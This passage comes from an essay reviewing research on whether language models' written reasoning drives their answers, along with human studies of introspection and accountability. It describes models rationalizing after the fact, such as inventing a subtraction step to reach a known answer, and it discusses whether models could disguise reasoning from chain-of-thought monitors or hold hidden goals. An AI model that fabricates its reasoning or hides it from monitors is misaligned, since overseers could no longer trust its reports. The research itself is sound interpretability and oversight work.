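Here *m*(*x*) is the share of answers that match the original when the model has only a fraction *x* of its reasoning. The area is 0 if cutting the text never changes the answer, and it grows as more answers change. For the second test, *x* is the fraction of the reasoning that comes before the mistake. The table gives five of the eight results.

| Questions | Area when the text is cut | Area when it contains a mistake | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
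|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra (AQuA) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| Logic (LogiQA) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| Completing a text (HellaSwag) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

Reasoning changed the answer to more than 60 per cent of the algebra questions and fewer than 10 per cent of the science questions. Answers that depend on the reasoning are not always more accurate. On the logic questions, reasoning changed many answers but barely raised the score, and on HellaSwag it lowered it.

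Model size also mattered. On seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion parameters was more likely to change its answer after reasoning than the one with 175 billion. In addition problems, the answers depended less on the written working when the model was larger or the sum was easier. A natural explanation is that models rely on the text when they can't solve the problem without it. But these models date from 2023, before developers began training models to reason at length, and Lanham and colleagues had no independent way to find out how the models reached their answers.

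### Errors in easy and hard problems

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) directly tested the explanation about difficulty. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps, changed one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. The model could follow the error to a wrong answer, point it out and correct it, or reach the right answer without acknowledging the error.

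Google's Gemma-2-9B followed the error in 3.9 per cent of cases on grade-school maths problems, 22.3 per cent on exam questions and 40.9 per cent on a collection of harder reasoning tasks. Its ordinary accuracy on the three sets was 86.5, 74.8 and 57.9 per cent. But the maths problems were the only ones in which the researchers had altered numbers. Elsewhere they had inserted misleading sentences, such as a confident claim that a wrong option was correct. They therefore ran the missing combinations:

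| What the researchers inserted | Followed on grade-school maths | Followed on multi-step arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong number or operation | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| A misleading sentence | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Both kinds of error had more effect on the harder task. Jia and Mu attribute 98.8 per cent of the variation that their statistical model explains to difficulty and 0.8 per cent to the kind of error. But in the table, a wrong number misled the language model more than three times as often as a misleading sentence on multi-step arithmetic, so the kind of error matters a great deal when the error is in the calculation itself.

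The best evidence comes from the exam questions, which all have the same format. The model followed the inserted error in 7.5 per cent of cases in high-school psychology and 53.7 per cent in global facts. The second figure may be high because questions about global facts mostly call for recall, and a model that doesn't know a fact may accept whatever is in the text. In that case the inserted sentence works like the professor's opinion in a hint experiment, and the result shows that a text can sway the model, but not that the model needed its own reasoning to answer the original question.

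Meta's Llama-3.1-8B showed a similar pattern, with rates of 12.4, 62.8 and 65.5 per cent. A model that DeepSeek trained for reasoning did not, and followed only 2.7 per cent of the errors in the exam questions. Those questions were hard for it (it answered 52 per cent of them correctly), so a difficult question doesn't always make a model follow its written reasoning. All three models are small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

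The labels are also uncertain. Among cases where the error was not followed, the share labelled as silent recoveries went from 4 to 89 per cent when the instructions to the judging model changed. The count of followed errors did not change with the instructions, but two human annotators counted fewer. In a random sample of the harder reasoning tasks, they found that the model had followed the error in 24 per cent of cases, compared with 44 per cent in the original labels. The order of the three sets stayed the same.

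*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) used a stricter test and found a different pattern. For each step, the researchers prepared a version that pointed to a different, predictable answer, and counted the step as effective only if the model gave that answer. The stronger of their two models used its steps more reliably, while the weaker one's steps stopped determining its answers as the tasks got harder. These results may differ from Jia and Mu's because a struggling model is easily misled by an error but bad at following a particular step to the answer it implies. Jia and Mu's test counts any wrong answer, so it would not distinguish being misled by a step from following it.

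### Removing one sentence at a time

Both of these studies altered steps. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, deleted them instead, one sentence at a time, from the reasoning of 16 models on up to six kinds of task. *Necessity* is the share of deletions that changed the answer. *Sufficiency* is the share of sentences that produced the same answer when the model saw only that sentence and the question. They combine the two:

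*score* = *necessity* × (1 − *sufficiency*)

If deleting two sentences out of six changes the answer, and one of the six is enough by itself, the score is 0.33 × 0.83, or about 0.28. The table shows some results for judging whether a film review is positive and for grade-school maths.

| Model | Necessity, reviews | Sufficiency, reviews | Necessity, maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% |
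| Claude Opus 4.6-R | 14.8% | 91.4% | 4.8% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5% | 79.5% | 1.4% |
| Grok-4 with reasoning | 1.4% | 96.8% | 15.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 32-billion version | 39.8% | 44.3% | 91.3% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% |

Basu and Chakraborty conclude that most models' reasoning is decorative. They call Kimi's written reasoning in maths "scaffolding" because Kimi got 96 per cent of the problems right with it and 2 per cent without it, yet deleting any one sentence almost never changed the answer. They classify only o4-mini and the DeepSeek models as genuine reasoners on both tasks, and they credit this to reinforcement learning, training that rewards a model for good results.

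Deleting one sentence is a weak test of whether the reasoning matters, because people and models repeat themselves. If a model writes the total of a bill twice, deleting either total leaves the other, so necessity is zero. Basu and Chakraborty reply that a necessity of 0.1 per cent would require an absurd number of independent routes to the answer, at least 1,000. But their inequality sets only an upper limit on the number of routes, which is one divided by the necessity. A necessity of 0.1 per cent therefore allows up to 1,000 routes but doesn't require that many, and two are enough to make every single deletion harmless. Kimi's results look like this, since removing all the reasoning ruined its score but removing any one sentence didn't.

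The high sufficiency figures are also unsurprising, because the model could still read the review, and most people could tell from that alone whether it was positive.

The results for o4-mini look like an error. A review is either positive or negative, so random guessing would match the model's earlier answer about half the time. In the table, o4-mini matched it 1.6 per cent of the time, even though it could see the review. The program probably often failed to find an answer in the model's reply and counted that as a change, which would also inflate necessity. An early version of the study's program had already misread Claude Opus's answers in a task about news topics and put necessity at 73 per cent. After a correction, it was 3.5 per cent.

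Without o4-mini, the case for reinforcement learning rests mainly on the DeepSeek models, which are smaller models trained on the output of the full R1. Basu and Chakraborty also classify Grok-4 as a model without such training partly based on its behavior, because its developer has not disclosed its training. It is therefore circular to use that classification as evidence that training makes the difference.

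### When the test changes the result

Ericsson and Simon worried that asking people to explain themselves would change their thinking. Altering a model's text can have a similar effect. In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) studied this effect in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, as it added three-digit numbers in stages.

To add 111 and 435, the model would write 111 + 400 = 511, then 511 + 30 = 541, then 541 + 5 = 546. The researchers changed the 511 in the second step to 611 and checked whether the model's next number was 641, which follows from the altered text, or 541, which is right. They made such changes at five points in 256 addition problems. On average, the model wrote the number that followed from the altered text 39.3 per cent of the time. Even when it only had to copy a finished total, it copied the altered total about half the time and otherwise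 gave the original.

The researchers also let the model continue freely after an error and read 60 of the results. In 73 per cent, the model pointed out the mistake and corrected it, and in 3 per cent it followed the mistake to a wrong total. In 13 per cent, it gave the correct total even though the working above led to a different one. In 10 per cent, it made up a step to get back to the right answer. For example, when the researchers changed 252 + 100 to 252 + 500, the model subtracted 325 to reach 427, the correct sum of 252 and 175. This is a plain case of post-hoc rationalization, though the researchers had created the need for it.

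Kang and colleagues suspected that altering a number can make a model stop using it, which would undermine the usual inference that if a model ignores an altered number, it was not using that number. They tested this by manipulating attention, the mechanism that sets how much a model draws on each earlier token as it processes the current one. They recorded attention patterns from 20 unaltered sums and imposed them on the model while it read altered sums. For the second addition, the share of answers that followed the altered number rose from 21.1 to 73.3 per cent. With patterns from other altered sums, the share was only 14.7 per cent, so imposing recorded patterns was not enough by itself to cause the rise.

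When the model reads a number that doesn't fit, it seems to rely less on that number and get the right one from elsewhere. In an ordinary sum, it may still rely on the written step. So in Jia and Mu's easy maths problems, where the model recovered from nearly every error, it may have been using some of the steps they call decorative until the researchers changed them.

Forcing attention onto a number may make the model use the number more than it normally would. The result also comes from one step of one simple task, and most of the other steps showed the pattern less strongly. Altering a step can also mislead. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* points out that the answer may change only because the model is rereading a text that now contradicts itself. The size of an effect in one of these tests is therefore an uncertain guide to how much the model relied on the step before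 the intervention.

A step's position in the chain also affects the result. Jia and Mu's models followed 33.5 per cent of errors a quarter of the way through the text and 22.5 per cent three-quarters of the way through. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes a "reasoning horizon" at which steps have the most influence on the answer. Basu and Chakraborty, who cite the work, put the horizon at 70 to 85 per cent of the chain's length but say that influence vanishes there. The 2026 paper's result needn't conflict with Jia and Mu's, because an early error gives the model more text in which to build on it, while the 2026 paper measured how corrupting a step affected its support for the answer. An average over all the steps will hide these differences.

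### Clues that take work to use

If models depend on their written reasoning most when a task is too hard to do without it, they should also depend on it to use a cue that is hard to work out. A model can follow a professor's opinion without writing out any steps. But suppose the cue gives the number of the correct option as the remainder when 7 × 58 is divided by 4. A model that can't calculate this internally has to write that 7 × 58 is 406 and that the remainder is 2, and anyone reading its answer to a chemistry question will notice the arithmetic.

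METR made this argument in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). Its researchers gave models clues to questions they could not otherwise answer, and had an automated monitor read the reasoning. According to METR's *June–August 2025 progress report*, when a model needed its chain of thought to use a clue, the text almost always contained enough information for the monitor to detect that use.

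METR recommends treating a chain of thought as a scratchpad rather than as a story about the model's reasoning. A scratchpad doesn't have to list everything that influenced the answer. METR asks whether the text contains enough for developers to monitor the model in practice, which is a lower standard than the acknowledgement rate. In the chemistry example, the monitor would catch the model even if it never wrote that the clue had decided its answer. Zaman and Srivastava defend such text as an explanation, but METR's argument would hold even if it weren't one.

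The result is less surprising than it may seem, because a model that has to work through a clue in writing can hardly avoid mentioning it unless it disguises the work. METR's finding is useful evidence that the models it tested rarely managed that. The finding does not show that models would reveal a cue that takes no work to use, such as deference to an expert or a preference for the first option. Whether a clue requires written work also depends on the model. Lanham and colleagues found that larger models could do without written steps on more questions, so a clue that forces one model to write out its arithmetic may leave no trace in the text of a stronger one.

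### Necessary text that misleads

A model may need its reasoning text to reach an answer even if the text is a poor account of how it got there. Suppose a woman lists the pros and cons of two flats. When the list starts to favor the first, she notices her disappointment and takes the second. She would not have chosen it without the list, but anyone who read the list would misunderstand why she did. A model's answer may likewise depend on its reasoning text for something other than what is written there.

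Writing out reasoning might help only because it gives the model more computation. A model does some processing for every token, so a longer text means more processing before the answer, whatever the words mean. Lanham and colleagues tested this by replacing the reasoning with rows of dots, which did not raise accuracy on any of their eight sets of questions. That is evidence against the idea for a model that has not been trained to use dots. Kang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Jacob Pfau and others as evidence that extra computation can account for part of the benefit.

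The choice of words might also carry information that a human reader would miss. Rewording would then remove the benefit, but in Lanham and colleagues' test, accuracy barely changed on almost all the question sets, so a hidden code in the wording is unlikely for that model. The test is weaker evidence about what the text leaves out, because a good paraphrase of a one-sided argument leaves out the same things.

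Basu and Chakraborty report a possible case in which a model's written reasoning matters more for its presence than its content. Deleting sentences changed 55 per cent of the maths answers of Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. Shuffling the sentences left its attention to the text the same on average, while larger models' attention usually changed. They conclude that the small model was responding to the position of the text and not reading it for meaning. This conclusion rests on 50 questions and on attention alone, so it is a suggestion at most. A model could pay the same amount of attention to a shuffled text and still get something different from it.

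Written reasoning can also help produce the answer, just as it appears to, and still leave out a deciding factor. For example, an argument for the professor's answer can pass a necessity test without ever mentioning him, because the model may have needed the argument to reach that answer.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, looked inside five small models for such gaps. They used a tool that breaks a model's activations down into features, many of which correspond to recognizable concepts, and compared the features active when the model answered directly with those active when it answered after reasoning. Removing the features common to both made the answer much less probable, while removing the same number of other active features had almost no effect. The reasoning and the direct answer thus drew on some of the same concepts, and the answer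 depended on them. But in a case study, some of the concepts that the answer depended on did not appear in the written text.

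## When people and models report their own decisions accurately

Planting a cue tests people on an influence that the experimenter expects them to miss. It doesn't show how well they know the ordinary considerations behind a decision, such as how much the size of a flat mattered to them. Adam Morris, a psychologist at Princeton University, helped run two studies in 2025 that measured this knowledge, one with people and one with language models. In both, the self-reports were often accurate.

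### Estimating weights from choices

Suppose Ana is choosing between flats that differ in size, quiet and light, and each flat has a score from 0 to 1 on each attribute. In a common model of such choices, she gives every attribute a weight, *w*, multiplies it by the flat's score, *x*, and adds up the results:

*value* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *w*₃*x*₃

Ana then takes the flat with the higher value. One choice reveals little about her weights, but after she has made many, a researcher can calculate which weights best predict her choices. The researcher then asks her how much each attribute mattered.

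| Attribute | Weight estimated from her choices | Weight she reports | Flat A's score | Flat B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 80 | 60 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Quiet | 50 | 70 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Light | 20 | 20 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The correlation, *r*, measures how closely the two sets of weights rise and fall together. It is 1 if they match perfectly, 0 if they show no such relationship and −1 if they run in opposite directions. Both sets average 50, so Ana's estimated weights differ from their average by 30, 0 and −30, and her reported weights by 10, 20 and −30. Multiplying these differences in pairs and adding the results gives 1,200. The squared differences add up to 1,800 for the first set and 1,400 for the second, so:

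*r* = 1,200 ÷ √(1,800 × 1,400) ≈ 0.76

The correlation is fairly high, but Ana is wrong about what matters most to her. By her estimated weights, flat A is worth 92 and flat B 82, so she takes A. By the weights she reports, A is worth 78 and B 90, so she should have taken B. The correlation also doesn't reflect differences in scale. If she had reported 40, 25 and 10, exactly half the estimated weights, the correlation would be 1.

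### Choosing homes and films

In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025), Morris, Carlson and colleagues had each person make 100 choices between options described by nine attributes. Two groups of Americans chose between imaginary rental homes. A third group chose between real films, using ratings of qualities such as plot and dialogue, and then had to watch the trailer of a film they had picked. The researchers told everyone at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, but did not say they would ask about it later.

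The correlation between reported and estimated weights averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two home studies and 0.57 in the film study. Some people, including about half of those choosing homes, used a single attribute, so they only had to name it to get a perfect score. Without them, the averages were 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52.

People don't always add up weighted scores as Ana does. Morris and colleagues allowed for three shortcuts: using only one attribute, giving equal weight to every attribute that matters, and noting which option is better on each attribute but not by how much. Counting combinations of these shortcuts and the full calculation, there are six possible methods. Only 40 per cent of people used the full calculation. Earlier researchers had assumed everyone did, so they may have misjudged how well people knew their own methods.

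Between 35 and 47 per cent of participants described their whole method correctly, compared with about 17 per cent expected from guessing. The rest got some part of it wrong, even though the researchers had explained each shortcut in plain language. Accuracy varied from near perfect to worse than chance, and people who rated themselves as more insightful were not detectably more accurate.

The researchers also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the results for homes. On average they expected a correlation of 0.44, and the highest prediction, made by only three of them, was 0.80. They underestimated how well people knew their weights, but they were almost exactly right in expecting 36 per cent of people to describe their method correctly.

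A person can report her weights accurately without special access to her own mind. She may know what most renters care about, or notice that she keeps picking the larger home. Morris and colleagues tested this with a harder version of Nisbett and Wilson's outsider comparison. They showed each observer all the choices one person had made and asked for that person's weights and method. They paid observers a bonus for accuracy but did not offer one to the people who had made the choices.

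The observers' correlations averaged about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, compared with 0.80 and 0.57 for the people who made the choices. The choosers were also more likely to identify the right method, though the evidence for that difference is weaker. Common sense and attention to behaviour can therefore explain much of people's accuracy, especially about homes, but not all of it.

The choosers might have had an advantage over the observers because they knew their own past. Someone who has always hated small rooms could report that without remembering anything about the experiment. But people with more experience of renting homes or choosing films were no more accurate, and observers did no better when their background was similar to the chooser's. These findings make this explanation less likely but don't rule it out.

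People may also have remembered a rule they had given themselves. Someone who is told to notice how she makes 100 similar choices between homes listed in a table may soon decide to take the bigger home and keep doing so. Ericsson and Simon's theory predicts that she will report this rule correctly, because she was attending to it as she used it. An observer would have to infer it from her choices. Her report would be true, but it wouldn't show that she could also report influences she had never put into words.

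### Parents choosing schools

Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They asked people to choose among three imaginary high schools 14 times. The schools differed in seven attributes, such as graduation rate and average test score. People then said what percentage of their decisions depended on each attribute. The correlation between these reported weights and the weights inferred from their choices averaged 0.54 for 202 parents of children of high-school age, and between 0.47 and 0.52 in the other three studies. If people had chosen by the weights they reported, 16 to 21 per cent of their choices would have been different. Cash and Oppenheimer conclude that school-choice policies rely on self-knowledge that parents often lack.

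Part of the shortfall comes from measurement error. Cash and Oppenheimer simulated parents who chose by exactly the weights that the real parents had reported. Even these simulated parents reached a correlation of only 0.77, because 14 choices are too few to estimate seven weights precisely. Dividing the real parents' correlation of 0.54 by 0.77 suggests that it might have been about 0.70 if the researchers had measured their weights exactly.

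The two teams also calculated different correlations. Morris and colleagues compared the nine attributes within each person, while Cash and Oppenheimer compared people on one attribute at a time. If every parent cared most about graduation rates and knew it, that shared knowledge would raise the correlations that Morris and colleagues calculated. It wouldn't raise those in the school study, which tested whether the parents who said they gave graduation rates unusual weight really did. Common sense therefore helps people much more on the first measure, so the gap between 0.80 and 0.54 doesn't show that people know less about how they choose schools than about how they choose homes.

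In one of the school experiments, some people also saw an overall grade for each school, from A+ to F, which was somewhat like a planted cue. Across four versions of the experiment, the grade's estimated weight averaged between 12 and 17 per cent, but people reported only 6 to 12 per cent. They seem to have understated how much they relied on someone else's verdict, much as models often leave out a professor's opinion. But the method could explain part of the difference. It can't produce an estimated weight below zero, so random variation in people's choices would give the grade some weight even for those who ignored it.

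### Models with random preferences

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) gave models preferences that common sense couldn't predict. They fine-tuned, or further trained, two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, on 5,000 choices by 100 characters. Macbeth, for example, always chose among flats that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. The researchers drew each character's weight for every attribute at random between −100 and 100, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The training data included his choices but not his weights.

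After fine-tuning, the models' new choices followed the assigned weights closely, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.87. The researchers then asked the models to imagine making further choices as each character, and to report only how heavily they were weighing each attribute. The reported weights correlated with the weights estimated from the models' choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini.

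The models could not have worked out their weights by observing their own choices, because they reported the weights in separate conversations. Common sense doesn't explain the result either, because when the researchers asked the original models the same questions, the answers correlated with the fine-tuned models' weights at only 0.10 and −0.01.

Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models to report their weights more accurately, using the correct weights for half the characters and testing on the other half. They repeated this with the halves swapped. They also tested the models on 100 characters who had not appeared in any of the experiment's training. For these characters, the models had to rely on existing associations, for instance about which breakfast cereal Jean Valjean would like.

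| Weights that the model reported | GPT-4o, before and after training | GPT-4o-mini, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights from fine-tuning | 0.54 → 0.74 | 0.50 → 0.75 |
| Weights the model already had | 0.46 → 0.71 | 0.40 → 0.70 |

The gain carried over to the weights the models already had. This makes the models' reports more useful, but it is weaker evidence of self-knowledge. A model's existing weights for cereal are mostly common sense, so another model might have guessed them just as well. The researchers did not test another model on this task. Training may also have taught the models how to express an answer, for example by using negative numbers for attributes that counted against an option. That would raise the correlation even if the models' self-knowledge had not improved.

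Plunkett and colleagues compare the trained models' scores with the 0.80 that people reached when choosing homes. The models' test was harder in one respect, because their weights were random and common sense couldn't help them. Common sense did help outside observers of people reach 0.63. But the models, unlike the people, had seen 50 sets of correct answers.

### Acting on a preference before reporting it

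In a follow-up with Alibaba's Qwen3 models, *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) found that a model can act on a preference long before it can report it. Models of every size learned to choose according to randomly assigned weights, but only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, began to report those weights accurately. The researchers then retrained that model with better settings. Early in training, its choices matched the assigned weights at 0.82, but its reports matched its choices at only 0.25. Later in training, these figures rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything.

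A language model processes text through a series of layers. The researchers removed the effects of fine-tuning one layer after another and found that the later, accurate version of the model stored its preferences five or six layers earlier than the earlier version did. They suspected that a model can describe a preference only if the preference is stored early enough for the later layers to put it into words. To test this, they limited fine-tuning to the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 40 layers in a 14-billion-parameter model that had failed to report its weights. It then reported them much more accurately. This is good evidence that where that model stores its preferences affects how accurately it reports them, though the researchers don't know why preferences move to earlier layers during ordinary training.

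Atkinson and colleagues also checked whether models use the same internal parts to choose and to report. They built 32 pairs of models that chose equally well, with one accurate and one inaccurate reporter in each pair, and scored how similar each model's activity was during the two tasks. On a scale where 1 means identical patterns, the accurate reporters averaged 0.34 and the inaccurate ones 0.08. The groups overlapped, so a low score doesn't show that a particular model's reports are wrong. They suggest that an accurate reporter with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", a model whose reports are right but don't come from whatever drives its choices.

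The same fine-tuning examples could teach a model two separate things: to pick flats with low ceilings when playing Macbeth, and that Macbeth likes low ceilings. The model could then report this preference correctly without examining its own decision process, just as a patient who has read her medical notes can give her blood pressure without measuring it. Plunkett and colleagues accept that something like this may explain their results and do not claim that their models introspected.

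### Whether models know more than an observer

Felix Binder and colleagues ran an experiment on models that resembles the comparison between choosers and observers. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, they trained one model to predict its own behaviour in imaginary situations and trained a second on records of how the first behaved. The first model predicted itself more accurately, so it seems to have used information that the records didn't contain. But it could have worked out what it would answer and then reported some feature of that answer, which wouldn't explain why it would answer that way.

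Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, asked models about their temperature, a setting that controls how random their word choices are. Models asked to write a crazy sentence often reported a high temperature even when it was low. They appeared to judge from the text, as any reader could, and the researchers found no sign that a model had special access to its own setting.

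Lindsey, who inserted the word "bread" into Claude's side of a conversation, is more optimistic. He cites research in which adding a fixed pattern to a model's activations made it take more risks and describe itself as risk-seeking. He takes this as a sign that such reports are partly introspective. But the pattern might also have made risk more prominent in everything the model wrote, including its description of itself.

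Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found a similar ambiguity in Lindsey's tests of whether models can detect planted concepts. They added a condition that left the activations unchanged but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some topic. Two open-weight models that had seemed to detect planted concepts often reported one in this condition too. The models may have noticed only that something was unusual. The paper also argues that a report can depend on a model's internal state without the model representing that state as its own. A program that prints a warning when a number gets too large depends on that number, but we wouldn't call this introspection.

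These doubts concern how a model produces an accurate report. They matter most where nobody can check the report against behaviour, because a method that worked for trained preferences, such as those behind Macbeth's choice of flats, may fail for a motive that nobody trained into the model.

### Identifying a state without explaining it

Developers can also try to describe a model's internal state without asking it. In 2026 Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into English. One adapted copy of the model, the verbalizer, writes a short description of an activation. Another copy, the reconstructor, uses only that description to estimate the original activation. Training rewards the verbalizer when the estimate is close to the original.

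Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a description can score well on this test and still be wrong about what the activation does. Their example is a description with two claims, that the activation responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first claim to find the right activation. Replacing the second with a claim that the model was estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as far as the new wording moved the reconstruction. Similarly, you could find a man at a station from the description "the one in the red coat waiting for his wife", even if he was waiting for a taxi.

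Anthropic's own tests partly support this argument. Its researchers removed individual claims from descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstructions became. Removing true claims worsened them more than removing false ones, but false claims related to the text were also more useful to the reconstructor than unrelated ones. The proportion of invented details didn't fall during training. However, the test covered only claims about the text the model had read, so it can't show how often claims about what the model was doing with that text are wrong.

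Changing the model's internal state and observing the result is a better check. When researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found an internal feature that seemed to represent Texas. They replaced it with one for California, and the model answered Sacramento. Anthropic has also used its autoencoders for such tests. In one, the description of an activation indicated that Claude planned to end a line of verse with "rabbit". The researchers changed the word to "mouse", reconstructed an activation from each description, and steered the model with the difference between the two. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time.

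Anthropic advises users to treat the descriptions as hypotheses and check them by other means. Šekrst and Geld reply that such checks are hardest to find where people most want the tool, such as when they suspect a model has a hidden goal. Their argument shows that a good reconstruction is poor evidence that the descriptions are true, but it doesn't show that they are usually false.

The attribute-weight studies avoid this problem because researchers estimate each weight from its effect on choices. If Ana names the right attributes but misjudges how much they influenced her, her score falls. An autoencoder's description isn't penalized in this way if it identifies the right state but is wrong about that state's influence.

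### How accurate reports and confabulation fit together

Someone can know her weights and still be wrong about another influence on the same choice. Morris and colleagues randomized the order of the two homes, so a preference for one side would not have looked like a preference for size or any other attribute, and they did not ask participants about position. A participant could have chosen the right-hand home whenever the two were nearly equal, reported her weights almost perfectly, and still denied that position had affected her, as the shoppers with the stockings did.

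The attributes in these studies were also much easier to report than the cues in the confabulation experiments. A table listed them by name, and all of them were sensible reasons to choose a home. Few people would think of where an item sits on a table, or a word pair they had memorized, as a reason. Morris and colleagues expect people to be less accurate in ordinary life, where attributes are often less explicit.

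The questions differed too. Plunkett and colleagues point out that studies of chain of thought usually test whether a model mentions an influence without being asked, while they named each attribute and asked the model how much it mattered. A model might leave a hint out of its reasoning and still report it when asked. But a direct question doesn't always help, as the shoppers' denials show.

A weight also summarizes many choices, whereas people in the confabulation experiments usually had to explain one. Ana's reported weights correlate at 0.76 with her real ones, but she would have chosen the other flat if she had followed them. If someone secretly swapped her choice and asked why she had picked flat B, she might say that she cares about quiet. The answer would probably come easily because she does care about quiet in general, but it would be a false explanation, since she never chose flat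 B.

Morris and colleagues propose an experiment that would combine the two kinds of evidence. Subtle visual cues can change how people weigh attributes, so researchers could use such a cue and then ask people how their weights had changed. Accurate answers would be hard to explain as common-sense guesses. Researchers could run the same test on models by measuring how much a professor's opinion shifts their answers over many questions, then asking the models how much weight they gave it.

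## What people do when their reasons are judged

Nobody graded the reasons that home-buyers and film-watchers gave in Morris's study, so the participants gained little by sounding sensible. Managers, forecasters and lawyers, however, often have to give reasons that satisfy someone else. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews research on this kind of pressure, including whether it changes how people think or only what they say they think.

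Suppose a company starts asking managers to explain their hiring decisions in writing, and the explanations become longer and more balanced. The managers may be weighing candidates more carefully, or they may be choosing as they always did and writing more carefully. Reading the explanations can't show which, so someone has to assess the choices separately, for example by checking how well the new employees do their jobs or whether swapping the names on two applications changes who gets hired.

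The timing of the demand for reasons also matters. In 1987 Tetlock and Jae Il Kim gave people part of someone's answers to a personality questionnaire and asked them to predict the rest. Some learned before reading the answers that they would have to justify their predictions, some learned this only after reading, and a third group never had to justify anything. The people who knew from the start made more accurate predictions than both other groups and were less overconfident. Those who learned late had the same reason to make a good impression but had already read the answers, so the early warning seems to have changed how people thought about the evidence.

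### Thoughts before and after taking a position

Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 people about affirmative action quotas, university tuition fees, a freeze on nuclear weapons and capital punishment. Some participants expected their answers to stay anonymous. The rest expected to justify their opinions to another participant in a taped conversation. Some of them knew that this person was consistently liberal, some knew that the person was consistently conservative, and some knew nothing about the person's views.

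Half the participants wrote down their thoughts about each issue and then marked their position on rating scales. The other half marked their position first. The experimenters told everyone that the written thoughts were confidential and that researchers at another institution would analyse them.

Two scorers rated the complexity of the thoughts from 1 to 7. Someone who wrote only that capital punishment is barbaric scored 1. Someone who felt that some crimes deserve death but worried about executing an innocent person scored 3. A score of 5 required some explanation of how these considerations fit together, such as supporting execution only for especially vicious crimes where guilt is beyond doubt. The table gives the average scores and the positions people marked on a scale from 1 to 7, where higher means more liberal.

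| Expected audience | Complexity, thoughts first | Complexity, position first | Position, thoughts first | Position, position first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Person with unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

People wrote the most complex thoughts when they had not yet taken a position and did not know their audience's views. Tetlock and colleagues call this pre-emptive self-criticism, because people try to anticipate objections from any side. When people knew the audience's views but had not yet taken a position, they moved towards those views.

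People who had already marked a position mostly defended it. Their thoughts were simpler if they expected to justify themselves than if they expected no audience. Taking a position did not have this effect by itself, since people with no audience wrote equally complex thoughts whether they marked their position before or after writing. The people who defended their condemnation of Julie and Mark in Haidt's interviews were in a similar situation, because they had given their verdict before the interviewer challenged it.

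These results suggest that accountability changes both what people think and what they say. Among people who listed their supposedly private thoughts before stating their positions, those who expected a liberal audience listed an average of 2.00 liberal and 0.49 conservative thoughts on each issue, while those who expected a conservative audience listed 1.49 and 0.93. When Tetlock and colleagues adjusted for these differences, the audience's effect on people's positions shrank but did not disappear, so the change in thoughts could explain only part of the change in positions.

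But the notes may not show what people believed. Someone about to meet a conservative has reason to rehearse arguments a conservative would accept, even if she finds them weak. Complexity is also a poor measure of good judgment. The highest average, 2.05, is well below the score for ambivalence about an issue. A person who considers more things may also consider irrelevant ones. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) cites another experiment from 1989 in which accountability made people more easily distracted by information of little value.

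People at work also adapt to their audience. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting in which staff from several advertising agencies discussed the text of an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to emphasize information that was acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information.

### Which audiences improve thinking

Lerner and Tetlock conclude that people are most likely to think carefully and self-critically if they learn that they are accountable before they form an opinion, and if the audience

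- has views they don't know,
- wants accuracy,
- cares about how they decide more than about any particular result,
- is reasonably well informed, and
- has a legitimate reason to ask.

Most of these conditions rule out an easier way to satisfy the audience. A person can't simply agree with an audience whose views she doesn't know, and bluffing a well-informed one is hard. The last condition is different, because someone who thinks the audience has no right to ask may resent the question and put little effort into her answer.

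Few workplaces meet all these conditions. Patil and colleagues point out that experimenters usually don't tell participants what counts as a good procedure, whereas organizations tend to publish rules. Once people know the rules, they can satisfy a judge by following them, even if the rules are bad.

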